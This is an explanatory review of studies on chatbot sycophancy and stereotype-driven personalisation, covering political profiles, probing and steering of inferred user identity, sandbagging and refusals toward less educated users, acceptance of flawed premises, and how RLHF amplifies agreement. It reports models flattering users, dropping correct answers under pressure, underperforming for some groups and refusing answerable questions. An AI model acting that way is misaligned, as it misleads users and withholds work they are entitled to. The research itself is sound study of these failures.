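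The scoring is less reliable. The judges ranked the identity-only shifts fairly consistently (correlations of at least 0.62 between each pair), but correlations fell as low as 0.38 for replies to a description plus an opinion. On 100 of those combined replies, the judges' average score correlated with human ratings at 0.63. The judges also gave +8.5 out of 10 to a mild reply to the air quality item, which called the regulations "well-intentioned", raised concerns about small businesses and suggested "a more balanced approach". If mild replies can score that high, a shift of seven points may be less dramatic than it sounds.

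Some of the conflicts between label and opinion may not be real. For the combined condition, GPT-4.1 wrote opinions in each group's voice, including opinions unusual for that group. In a published example, a member of the "Outsider Left" is supposed to argue the right-leaning side of a dilemma about parental leave but ends by calling for paid leave as a right. If conservatives' left-leaning passages similarly reverted to conservative views, then Kimi-K2.5 may have followed the user's argument in some of the cases where it seemed to ignore that argument.

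The study also covers only American politics, on a single left–right scale and with a typology from 2021. It is strong evidence that an explicit political profile moves many models' answers in the expected direction. Its evidence is weaker on the exact size of the shifts, the ranking of models and the cases of conflict. Because the profile stated who the user was, the experiment largely skipped the first step in the chain, in which a model infers this for itself.

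### Guessing who the user is

Most people don't tell a chatbot their politics, so in ordinary use its assumptions about their views often depend on indirect cues. Implicit personalisation means inferring a user's traits from such cues and adapting answers to them without being asked. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether stereotypes drive it. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated users belonged to 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status.

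Each conversation began with an introduction that either stated the user's group or left it out. The user then made six rounds of small talk, asking for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. These topics were neutral in some conversations, such as bread or watching films, and stereotypical of a group in others, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. The most demanding conversations combined a stated identity with another group's stereotypes, for example when a man talked about designing clothes.

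Neplenbroek and colleagues used probes to find out what each model had inferred about the user's identity. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text). The researchers trained the probes only on the introductions, to recognise the activations that occur when a user says "I am a woman" or says nothing about gender. They then applied the probes later in the conversation. They also asked the models about the user directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, with requests whose answers depend on the user's background.

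Stereotypical content strongly affected the demographics the models inferred for the user. The probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 7.4% of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian content. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when users asked directly about their own demographics, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. Indirect requests could reveal the assumption. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned being Korean.

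The effect was weaker when users stated their identity, but it did not always disappear. When a user's interests clashed with their stated gender, the probe on Llama identified the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The effect was stronger in Gemma, where the probe favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one for users who had said they were white or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Gemma's answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender between 7.8 and 26.3 percentage points more often than they did after neutral small talk.

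The researchers then tried to correct this by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They took the direction that the probe associated with the user's stated group, scaled it by a chosen factor and added it at several layers. The stated group then became the model's most likely completion of the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or race, age and so on) in at least 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The model's answers also mentioned the stated group more often, but when the factor was too large, they became repetitions of the group's name.

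Steering worked much less well when the user had stated nothing. Pushing the models towards the obvious target, the "no information" class, made their answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. The method could therefore replace a wrong assumption with a fact the user had supplied, but it couldn't prevent a model from making assumptions.

The probe figures are uncertain because a probe trained on short introductions may misread activations from a long conversation. The probe showed signs of this after neutral small talk, when it tended to classify Llama's and Gemma's users as children and some of its other classifications for Gemma became increasingly random. The changes in the models' answers are better evidence that the inference mattered, though they were smaller and appeared for fewer groups. The study also does not measure whether a model that inferred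 a trait, such as that the user was a woman, went on to assume that the user held particular opinions.

### Real histories and stored profiles

Jain and colleagues tested more of this process with 38 real people. From two weeks of conversations, models could infer many participants' politics fairly well. The participants rated explanations of ten American political topics, including immigration and climate change. For each topic, a model proposed a policy once with the participant's conversation history and once without it. Participants rated how similar each proposal was to their own views on a four-point scale.

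The history alone made no significant difference to these ratings, but they rose with how accurately the model had inferred the participant's politics. Each extra point of accuracy, on a scale from −2 to 2, went with a rise in similarity of 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Answers scored about a quarter to half a point higher when a model understood the user very well than when it had inferred nothing about them. This fits the three-step account well, because answers should match the user more closely when the earlier guesses are right.

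The measure would miss cases where a chatbot mirrors a view the user doesn't hold, though. If a chatbot wrongly assumed that the retiree strongly opposed carbon taxes and slanted its answer to match, the retiree would rate the answer as unlike their own views, and the chatbot would appear to have avoided mirroring. The study also tested only two models on this task, and the same people judged both the accuracy of the inference and the similarity of the answers.

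A second test measured agreement in personal advice. Jain and colleagues adapted ten stories from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided the storyteller was in the wrong, and asked five models "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest the storyteller was in any way at fault. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model saw either the participant's conversations or a memory profile summarising them.

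| Model | Rate without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini's 45-point increase matters for products with memory, but it is poor evidence that the model attributed any particular view to the user. The other results suggest that knowing the user did not cause it. Neither the user's gender and politics nor the model's grasp of their personality made a significant difference, and three of the models became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, after conversations that had nothing to do with the user. The memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the raw conversations lacked, and Gemini may have treated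 that instruction as a request to be kind.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues controlled for this by also testing every model with the wrong person's profile. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from a particular invented user, and tested 14 models. Placing that user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile changed it very little, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and programming lowered it slightly, unlike the irrelevant conversations in the advice test. So in this experiment, the effect depended on the fit between profile and message. But the messages contained claims, so the profile strengthened an opinion-driven shift rather than producing an identity-driven one by itself.

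Commercial memory systems are harder to study because their makers don't publish how they work. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested GPT-4o through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. They created a Republican-leaning and a Democratic-leaning user, each with four opinions about guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, plus a neutral user with none. They gave ChatGPT the opinions either as custom instructions or through its memory, then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

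The answers to open political questions differed along party lines. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers and supporting school choice to the Republican user with custom instructions. Its suggestions to the Democratic user included automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy. Neither user had mentioned immigration or energy, so ChatGPT seems to have extended four opinions into a wider political outlook. Its answers to factual questions differed much less. It listed mostly the same scientific developments for everyone and gave mostly the same account of how climate change affects the world.

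This small qualitative study collected only one or two answers to each question, and ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. The problem shows in the study's measure of word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The Republican user's answers under memory and under custom instructions had an average overlap of 0.23, no higher than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers. The differences in content are still suggestive, and they fit the distinction between checkable and contested questions in the carbon tax example.

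### Do less educated users get worse answers?

The examples so far have mostly involved assumed political views. A more worrying possibility is that a chatbot gives some people false answers because it assumes they are ignorant. Perez and colleagues reported something like this in 2022. They added short biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and models answered less accurately for the "very uneducated" users. They called this sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance, although lower accuracy alone does not show intent.

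*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) extended the test to publicly available models and added a baseline without a biography. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The gaps were smaller on ordinary science exam questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not significant. Claude also refused to answer less educated, non-native users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It told one such user that a question seemed to lie beyond "your life experiences in your small village", although it could answer such questions and did so for other users.

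Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, did not find that models answer less accurately for uneducated users. They gave six models 750 hand-checked reasoning problems with a biography of an educated user, a biography of an uneducated user, or no biography. Neither biography changed accuracy significantly, and the models did very slightly better for the uneducated users than for the educated ones.

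The two results are less contradictory than they look. Both studies included Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, so a difference between models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The studies differed more obviously in their questions: Vaugrante and colleagues used arithmetic, science and common-sense problems and left out TruthfulQA, where the original effect had appeared. Unlike most sums, a question about a popular misconception involves a specific wrong belief that a model might attribute to an uneducated person. If models were adopting an assumed view, and not just giving worse answers in general, the effect should be strongest on misconceptions and weak or absent elsewhere. The published results roughly follow that pattern, but no one set out to test this explanation.

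The biographies are another weakness. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be caricatures, which could exaggerate the effect. Some of Claude's replies mocked the user in broken English, as if the biography were a request for comedy.

In a later study, *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models harmless medical questions as an anonymous user, a patient, a physician or a researcher. Answers were about 45% longer when the user gave any identity than when the user was anonymous. But the researchers dropped a planned score for completeness and measured only length, so their results don't show whether patients got worse answers than physicians.

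In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied the effect of how people write instead of using biographies. They made 190,911 variants of about 174,000 real requests for help with writing, varying the fluency, and ran them on 34 open models. The least fluent requests received substantially worse answers than the most fluent. The models didn't copy misspellings, but they mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. This is better evidence of a real disadvantage than biographies provide, because non-native speakers can be affected without saying anything about themselves, but it is weaker evidence of stereotyping, since a model could match a request's style without inferring anything about its writer.

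Stating an identity and sounding like a member of a group can have opposite effects. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), two open models completed sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. They refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but hardly ever refused when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the models react to explicit demographic words. Their dialect prompts were artificial (one began "Yo, I'ma need some help"), and they tested only refusals and the content of one-sentence completions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that experiments with declared identities predict how a chatbot treats people who never declare one.

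### Where tailoring becomes stereotyping

Some tailoring helps, as with the retiree's heating and petrol costs. Neplenbroek and colleagues accept that implicit personalisation can benefit users but argue that it should not be based solely on stereotypes.

One defence of such associations is that they are often statistically sound. Fu and colleagues use "stereotype" purely descriptively, to mean a model's inference from a group label to a political stance, and distinguish this from prejudice. They also point out that an accurate group average ignores differences between individuals. How often this leads to a wrong guess depends on the trait. In their description of Faith and Flag Conservatives, 97% identify with or lean towards the Republican Party, so a guess about party is nearly always right. Only 53% are sceptical of political compromise, so a chatbot that assumed this of every member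 would be wrong almost half the time.

A correct guess doesn't justify every use of it. If the retiree does oppose carbon taxes, the evidence on emissions is still the same. If the chatbot then argued that there shouldn't be a tax, it would only be repeating the retiree's own opinion while appearing to be an independent source.

Jain and colleagues think some mirroring of a user's perspective may help in personal advice but is inappropriate in political discussion. Good advisers do work from their clients' values, but they normally ask about those values or hear the client state them. A chatbot can do the same, or it can give a conditional answer: if keeping fuel bills down matters most to you, these are the strongest arguments against the tax, and if cutting emissions does, these are the strongest arguments for it. Either way, the retiree can see which values the answer depends on and reject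 them.

Users lose that opportunity when a chatbot doesn't disclose its guess. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment, the models almost never named the stereotyped group when users asked about themselves, even where the assumption shaped other answers. The researchers want chatbots to tell users when they have inferred an identity and to let users control how it is used. Jain and colleagues suggest displaying the memory profile in the chat and marking which details contributed to each answer. This would expose a wrong guess about the retiree, but a chatbot could still slant its answer after a correct guess.

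Chatbots also need a stricter rule for selecting facts than relevance to the user. In the political experiment, group descriptions more than doubled the share of replies that left out one side's facts. A user's profile can justify adding facts that bear on their circumstances, but a chatbot should not leave out the evidence on emissions because the user goes to church.

A developer could avoid some of this by withholding the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems may need to exclude or rewrite user profiles when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. This is awkward to apply in cases like the carbon tax conversation, where a single message can ask both whether the tax lowers emissions and how it would affect the retiree's heating bill. The profile is irrelevant to the first question but useful for the second, so the system would have to separate the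 questions before deciding when to give the model the profile.

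## Chatbots that accept the stereotypes and premises a user states

A user who complains about "rich city types" has stated the stereotype openly, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess it. The chatbot can dispute the stereotype, ignore it or accept it, and it can accept it without writing "you're right".

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, classify sycophantic replies by how they lean towards the user. Their categories include direct agreement, acceptance of a flawed premise, and praise or reassurance that misleads. They count a user's framing as a kind of premise, but it is worth separating the two, because a framing can mislead without containing a false statement. In the carbon tax conversation, the possibilities look like this:

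- Explicit agreement with a false claim: the user writes that carbon taxes do nothing for emissions, and the chatbot confirms it.
- Premise endorsement: the user asks why rich city types are so keen on the tax, and the chatbot suggests that they can take the train and won't notice the bill. It never checks whether the supporters are rich or live in cities.
- Adopting the framing: the user asks how country people can defend themselves against the tax, and the chatbot lists tactics. Every tactic may be sound, but the reply has accepted that the tax is an attack by the city on the country.
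- Validating feelings or self-image: the user claims to be the only one in the family who sees through the tax, and the chatbot praises their independent mind.

The last case is the hardest to judge, because there is nothing wrong with sympathising with someone worried about petrol prices. Li and colleagues call a reply sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards it, and the reply loses accuracy, scrutiny or a needed correction as a result. Sympathy about petrol meets the first two conditions but not the third. Praising the user for seeing through the tax meets all three, because the chatbot has no grounds for the praise. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is useful for thinking about the boundary between sympathy and sycophancy but is not a well-tested measure.

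### Why an agreement rate misleads

The obvious way to measure this is to count how often a chatbot goes along with the user. Ranaldi and Pucci (2023) did so in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, using models from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2. Two Mistral models agreed with users' stated views on politics and on language research about 62% of the time. In an early test of premise endorsement, Ranaldi and Pucci also made 600 requests to describe a poem, each naming the wrong author. The models tended to describe the poem under the wrong author's name.

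Neither result shows how much the user's words mattered. A model that leans left anyway will agree with left-wing users. A model that doesn't recognise Coleridge's "To Nature" has no basis for correcting a user who attributes it to someone else. The models accepted the wrong attribution less often when it named a public figure instead of a poet, which ignorance could explain about as well as deference to the user.

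A better measure, which Fu and colleagues used for political slant, is the change from the same model's neutral answer. For a yes-or-no claim, this is how often the model agrees with a view when the user states it, minus how often it gives the same answer when the user states no view.

Suppose chatbot A tells 60% of neutral users that carbon taxes do nothing, and 65% of users who already believe it. Chatbot B tells 5% of neutral users and 40% of believers. A agrees with believers more often, but its rate is only 5 points higher for them than for neutral users, compared with 35 points for B. A's main problem is that it lacks information about the evidence.

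### False beliefs about checkable facts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this measure on a large scale in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They put 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese search queries to Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and on. They asked each question first without a user opinion, then with the user believing the answer was yes, then with the user believing it was no. Each model answered "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

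| Model | No opinion | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 29.3 | 41.4 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek | 21.0 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 19.9 | 26.9 | 18.5 |
| Doubao | 12.5 | 21.6 | 15.5 |
| Doubao, reasoning | 21.1 | 31.1 | 21.8 |

Qwen with reasoning agreed with 41.4% of the false beliefs. But it would have been wrong on 29.3% of the questions anyway, so the net effect of the user's opinion was about 12 percentage points.

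Accuracy can also mislead. Doubao with reasoning answered about 63% of questions correctly whether or not the user stated a false belief, but its wrong answers rose by 10 percentage points when the user did, because it gave far fewer "Uncertain" answers. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked each question across conditions and separated three changes: from correct to wrong, from correct to uncertain, and from uncertain to wrong. With reasoning on, 56.1% of Qwen's uncertain answers and 39.8% of Doubao's became wrong answers that matched the user's belief. Reasoning made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "Uncertain", but more likely to change an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one.

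In the carbon tax conversation, a chatbot that switches to the wrong answer tells the user that the tax does nothing. One that retreats might say that nobody knows, although it would have told a neutral user that emissions usually fall. The second reply doesn't endorse the user's belief, but it still withholds the correct answer.

Even a change from neutral needs to be checked against the model's answers when the user states the opposite opinion. DeepSeek without reasoning gave almost the same share of wrong answers whether the user was wrong or right, so on balance it didn't follow the user, even though it had the highest rates of switching from correct to wrong (12.1%) and of retreating from correct to uncertain (18.4%). Any stated opinion seems to have unsettled its answers. With reasoning on, all three models made clearly more errors when the user was wrong than when the user was right.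 Some of that movement could be reasonable if a user's belief counts as evidence.

Liu and colleagues also tried telling the models not to accommodate a user's false view. This worked well for Qwen with reasoning, whose correct answers rose from 56.1% to 63.3%. Doubao without reasoning gave fewer wrong answers, down from 21.6% to 12.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 42.1% to 37.8%, and half of all its answers were now "Uncertain". Measuring only the agreement rate would miss the fall in correct answers and make the instruction look like a great success. One-word answers make these changes easy to count but leave out the explanations and caveats that an ordinary reply would contain.

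### When the user voices a stereotype

There is much less evidence on stereotypes about social groups. Ideally, researchers would ask a chatbot who supports carbon taxes, then ask again after the user has attributed that support to rich city types, and again after the user has attributed it to students who have never paid a bill. They would repeat this for many groups and several current models, using free-form answers. No published study seems to have done quite this, but a few come close.

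Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They used BBQ, an established test of social bias in question answering, and asked five model families to choose between people of different ages or incomes. Each model answered with no added cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the matching cue favouring the other. The cues included a user's personal preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result and a claim about what a thoughtful AI assistant would do.

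The cues moved the models' choices by 17.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points when the researchers reran the neutral version. About a tenth of the significant effects went against the cue, but for GPT-5.2 without reasoning the share was 73%. Such a model would look independent if measured only by its agreement rate, even though the cues strongly affected its choices.

The income questions also show how a biased model can agree with a user without being sycophantic. When a question concerned a negative trait, the models picked the poorer person 68% of the time without any cue. Cues against that stereotype changed their answers considerably more than cues in favour of it. The models would often have agreed with a user who voiced the stereotype, but they would have given most of those answers anyway.

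These numbers are weaker evidence about ordinary conversation than their size suggests. Blandfort and colleagues removed BBQ's "unknown" option, which a careful model might well have chosen, and their averages combine several kinds of cue. A preference for one group is also not quite the same as a stereotype about it.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) used more realistic conversations in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They had GPT-4o turn each of 200 offensive stereotypes about race, gender, religion and profession into a question that assumed the stereotype without stating it. If the model objected, the user pressed the point in four more messages, which appealed in turn to personal experience, other people's similar experiences, a news story or study, and the idea that the trait was innate. The score is roughly the number of replies, out of five, that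 a model gave before it first failed to challenge the stereotype.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet challenged stereotypes for an average of 2.73 replies, DeepSeek-R1 for 2.72 and GPT-4o for 1.23. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model averaged 0.72, so it often failed to challenge the stereotype in its first reply. GPT-4o did much better with false factual premises, averaging 2.92 replies. It apparently corrected factual errors more readily than stereotypes, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

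Hong and colleagues had no neutral version of the questions, so a low score could mean that a model deferred to the user, shared the stereotype or failed to notice it. GPT-4o scored 1.49 under a prompt that only encouraged independent thinking and 2.97 when explicitly instructed not to be sycophantic. This helps a little to separate the explanations, because GPT-4o could evidently recognise and challenge many of the stereotypes it had left unchallenged under the first prompt.

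Two further sources add little. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a panel of judge models found more bias in a Mistral model's writing under prompts designed to induce sycophancy than under neutral ones, but this was a single model. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, counts a reply as biased if it agrees with a biased view, even when the reply contains nothing biased of its own. Answering the remark about rich city types with "I can see why you'd say that, and it's a fair point" would therefore count as biased, but the test would not show whether the user's remark had caused the answer.

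### Framing and the user's self-image

There is far more evidence on personal advice, where users rarely state a checkable belief but often describe events in their own favour. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Its benchmark covers four behaviours: validating the user's feelings or outlook, giving vague guidance, accepting the user's framing, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is.

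They tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had GPT-4o label the replies. For the first three behaviours, a model's score is its rate minus the rate among human replies to the same questions. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the averages were:

| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 72% | 22% |
| Gives indirect guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the framing | 88% | 60% |

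Chatbots and people differ least in accepting a user's framing, because people usually accept it too. Cheng and colleagues therefore added 3,777 statements built on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. GPT-5 had the highest failure rate, at about 95%, although OpenAI had said it was designed to be less sycophantic. When one user wrote of having a "psycho girlfriend", Qwen's reply expressed sympathy about her "concerning behaviors", while GPT-5 in this case did not adopt the label and asked what had happened. The study had no human replies to these statements for comparison, and some of the assumptions may have been true.

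A human baseline also can't show that the user's side of the story changed the model's answer, because the model might just have laxer standards than Reddit commenters. To address this, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had sided with the poster and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's point of view. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude and Gemini, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because siding with both parties requires inconsistent moral judgements.

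It is a good test, but two things could inflate the figure. A retold story may leave out or soften the facts that made the narrator look bad, so the model is not always judging the same case. A model that cleared everyone would also score 100%, regardless of who was asking. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and results for the two Llama models they tried hardly changed. Much of the tendency to clear both sides therefore seems to come from leniency or from the way the story is told, and would occur even if the user were asking about somebody else.

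Stereotypes can also affect these judgements. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, looked at posts in which Reddit readers had blamed the writer. The models were more likely than average to blame the writer correctly if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to excuse the writer wrongly if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. So how readily a chatbot accepts a user's account may depend partly on who the user seems to be, as well as on the opinions they state.

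### How recent models compare

The most recent broad comparison, in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026), comes from outside the companies that make the models. It criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth as sycophancy even when deserved, and scores the two separately. A simulated user presses each model for a preferred answer over five messages and five replies. A judge model then marks whether the chatbot gave way on the substance and, in other scenarios, whether it responded properly to the feelings the user had shared.

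On the 390 scenarios about sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 27.4%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 42.3%, GLM 5.3 55.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.4%. The most common failure, seen in about a third of scenarios, was abandoning a well-supported position when the user insisted but offered no new evidence. The model had already given the well-supported answer, so ignorance can't easily explain this failure. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so single-message tests would have missed them.

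Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so the rates don't estimate how often these models flatter people in daily use. Where they had two versions of a scenario, they also preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, which puts that model at a particular disadvantage. The scenarios cover work, health, family and many other topics, so they don't isolate stereotypes.

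A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first cut the failure rate to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt added no facts about the user's situation, so the models must already have been able to give the better answer. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires this ability, but a model that fails for some other reason could also improve when told to be accurate.

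The same instruction made the models colder. Gemini's rate of failing to respond properly to users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. With this prompt, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9%, down from 64.4% originally, and it was no colder than before. They had tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the result suggests that a chatbot can express sympathy about the price of petrol and still tell the user that carbon taxes reduce emissions.

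## Whether training rewarded the agreement or left it open

A chatbot that follows its users has not necessarily misgeneralised anything. That diagnosis rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The feedback in training favoured accurate answers to factual questions and even-handed answers to contested ones.
2. The chatbot can give such answers.
3. In use, it follows the user's stated or assumed view instead.
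4. Its behaviour coherently fits the goal "match the user".

The second and third premises hold for many models. For example, Sharma and colleagues first checked that each of five chatbots could say who wrote 15 famous poems. The chatbots still often went along with a user who attributed one of those poems to the wrong poet. The fourth premise is less certain, because the models whose answers shifted most in response to a user's political group tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion.

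The first premise is the most doubtful. If the raters rewarded agreement, the chatbot's failure is specification gaming instead.

### What raters preferred

Sharma and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were level. A regression then found the weights α that best predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

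P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some checks. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so these crowdworkers rewarded both accuracy and agreement. Because the regression doesn't separate users who were right from those who were mistaken, it can't show whether accuracy or agreement would prevail when the user was wrong.

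Bhattacharjee and colleagues did separate them, in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival minus how often it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
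|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, as it should in good feedback. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, by a wide margin. Whether there should be a carbon tax is a contested question, and in two of the three datasets the feedback favoured siding with the user on contested questions. The "even-handed" half of the first premise therefore looks weaker than the "accurate" half.

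Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive replies that endorsed each one with replies that corrected it. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's false belief, so they probably made these mistakes because they couldn't tell which reply was right, rather than out of vanity.

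*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five more recent preference models stopped judging correctly when the user suggested a different answer. The rates ranged from 25% to 87% on school maths problems and from 22% to 55% on a broad set of exam questions. A developer who used the worst of these models would have rewarded agreement with many false claims, even if the original raters never intended to.

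Replacing human raters with a language model can introduce the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for 20 apparently harmless values. The scheme for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. They then trained copies of a small Llama model on either these schemes or schemes that rewarded the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the original schemes agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values.

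The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The gap is also small compared with the 37.9% rate of a copy trained with a neutral judge. Most of this model's agreement therefore came from something else, possibly including the instruction training it received before the experiment.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

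A slight preference among raters can still produce a large change in a chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average reward − w × drift

Here w is the penalty weight, and drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(reward/w), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

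Suppose every reply that agrees with a mistaken user receives 0.5 more reward than every correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/w), where w is the penalty weight. If w is 0.25, the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. A chatbot that agreed half the time before training would then agree 88% of the time, because its odds of agreeing would rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1.

This can happen even when raters are only slightly biased. In the standard model of preference learning, if the agreeing reply has a reward advantage of 0.5, raters choose it in about 62% of comparisons. After training, the chatbot gives the agreeing reply 88% of the time.

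The result also depends on the starting rate. With the same reward and penalty, a chatbot that agreed with 1% of mistaken users before training would agree with about 7% afterwards. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training barely amplifies this agreement when the starting model is confident of its own answer whatever the user thinks.

In practice, rewards vary among agreeing replies and among corrections. Training amplifies agreement exactly when the average of e^(reward/w), where w is the penalty weight, is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections, both drawn from the starting model. When the penalty is heavy and training changes little, it is enough to compare the two average rewards. When the penalty is light, a few replies with very high rewards can determine whether agreement increases. Suppose all corrections get a reward of 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0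 and the tenth, which is exceptionally well written, gets 1. The average reward for agreement is lower (0.1), but with a penalty weight of 0.25, a chatbot that started out agreeing 50% of the time ends up agreeing about 74% of the time.

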